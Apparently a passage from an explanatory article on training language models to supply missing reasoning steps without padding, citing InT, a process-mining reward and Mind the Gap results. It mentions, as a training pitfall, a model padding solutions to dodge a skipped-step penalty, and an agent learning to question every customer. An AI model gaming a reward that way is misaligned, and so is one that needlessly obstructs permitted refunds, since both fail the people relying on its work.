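Going back to just before the error hardly helped, because the model needed to know what to do next as well as where it had gone wrong. This supports showing the model the missing content instead of relying on a penalty, at least for problems it almost never solves. The reference also mattered, because replacements written without it led to solutions for only 47 problems.

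In training, the model imitated the correct opening and the replacement step but not the continuation. It then solved 202 of 235 test problems, compared with 162 when training left out the opening and 111 when training included the continuation. The researchers suggest that a model that doesn't learn the opening may start differently and reach a point where the replacement no longer fits. They think imitating the continuation limits what the model explores during later reinforcement learning.

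The full procedure added reinforcement learning with GRPO. Averaged over four test sets, the model scored 34.9 with both stages, 32.0 with reinforcement learning alone and 25.1 before either. (The paper's own averages, 33.7, 28.3 and 21.2, also include results on the training problems.) When the model was trained to imitate complete reference solutions before reinforcement learning, it averaged 21.2 on the same four tests. It assigned those solutions a much lower probability than its own text with one step replaced.

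InT replaces wrong steps, and Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for missing ones. But the same procedure could repair an omission when the next step depends on the missing one. In example B, the refund is the first wrong step, and the right replacement is the identity check. The training example would contain only the message, the order lookup and the check, so it would teach the missing action without penalizing the refund or the payment confirmation.

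### Steps that a model can leave out

If training penalizes every skipped step, a model can avoid the penalty by writing out every routine calculation. The student who goes directly from 2x + 6 = 10 to x = 2 would then learn to add a line that few readers need.

A reward can discourage both missing and unnecessary steps. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) compares a model's reasoning with a teacher model's. Fitness (F) falls when the model leaves out the teacher's steps, and precision (P) falls when it adds steps the teacher didn't use. The reward combines them into one score for the whole response using their harmonic mean, 2FP/(F + P).

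A short solution with a fitness of 0.8 and a precision of 1 has a combined score of 0.89. A solution that includes every required step but a lot of padding might have a fitness of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for a score of 0.67, so the short solution scores higher despite its gap. However, this reward treats the teacher's level of detail as correct. If the teacher writes 2x = 4, a solution that omits that line gets a lower score even though the answer follows without it.

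Process reward models may not provide the same protection against padding. Song and colleagues found that these models averaged 50.5 at recognizing redundant steps, about the same as guessing. A step is redundant if the solution stays correct without it. A reward model that penalizes gaps but can't recognize redundancy would push a model towards longer solutions.

The random additions in *Mind the Gap* also suggest that more steps aren't always better. Training Qwen2.5-Math on NuminaMath with these additions lowered its accuracy on three of the six tests, by up to 3.68 points. But the additions could have done harm because they were badly written or interrupted the argument, so the drop is only indirect evidence that the original omissions were harmless.

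In other experiments from the same project, the researchers deliberately removed steps from MetaMathQA. Models trained on the shortened solutions learned more slowly and were less accurate, by up to 27.83% after the most severe deletions. These deletions could include essential steps as well as routine ones. A more informative experiment would remove only steps that follow easily from the text and measure both accuracy and length.

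Agents have less freedom to skip steps than models writing a solution, because a model may be able to do a subtraction without writing it down, but an agent can't verify a customer without carrying out the check. But a shop that refunds small sums without checks still needs training examples where the agent issues the refund immediately, or the agent may learn to question every customer.
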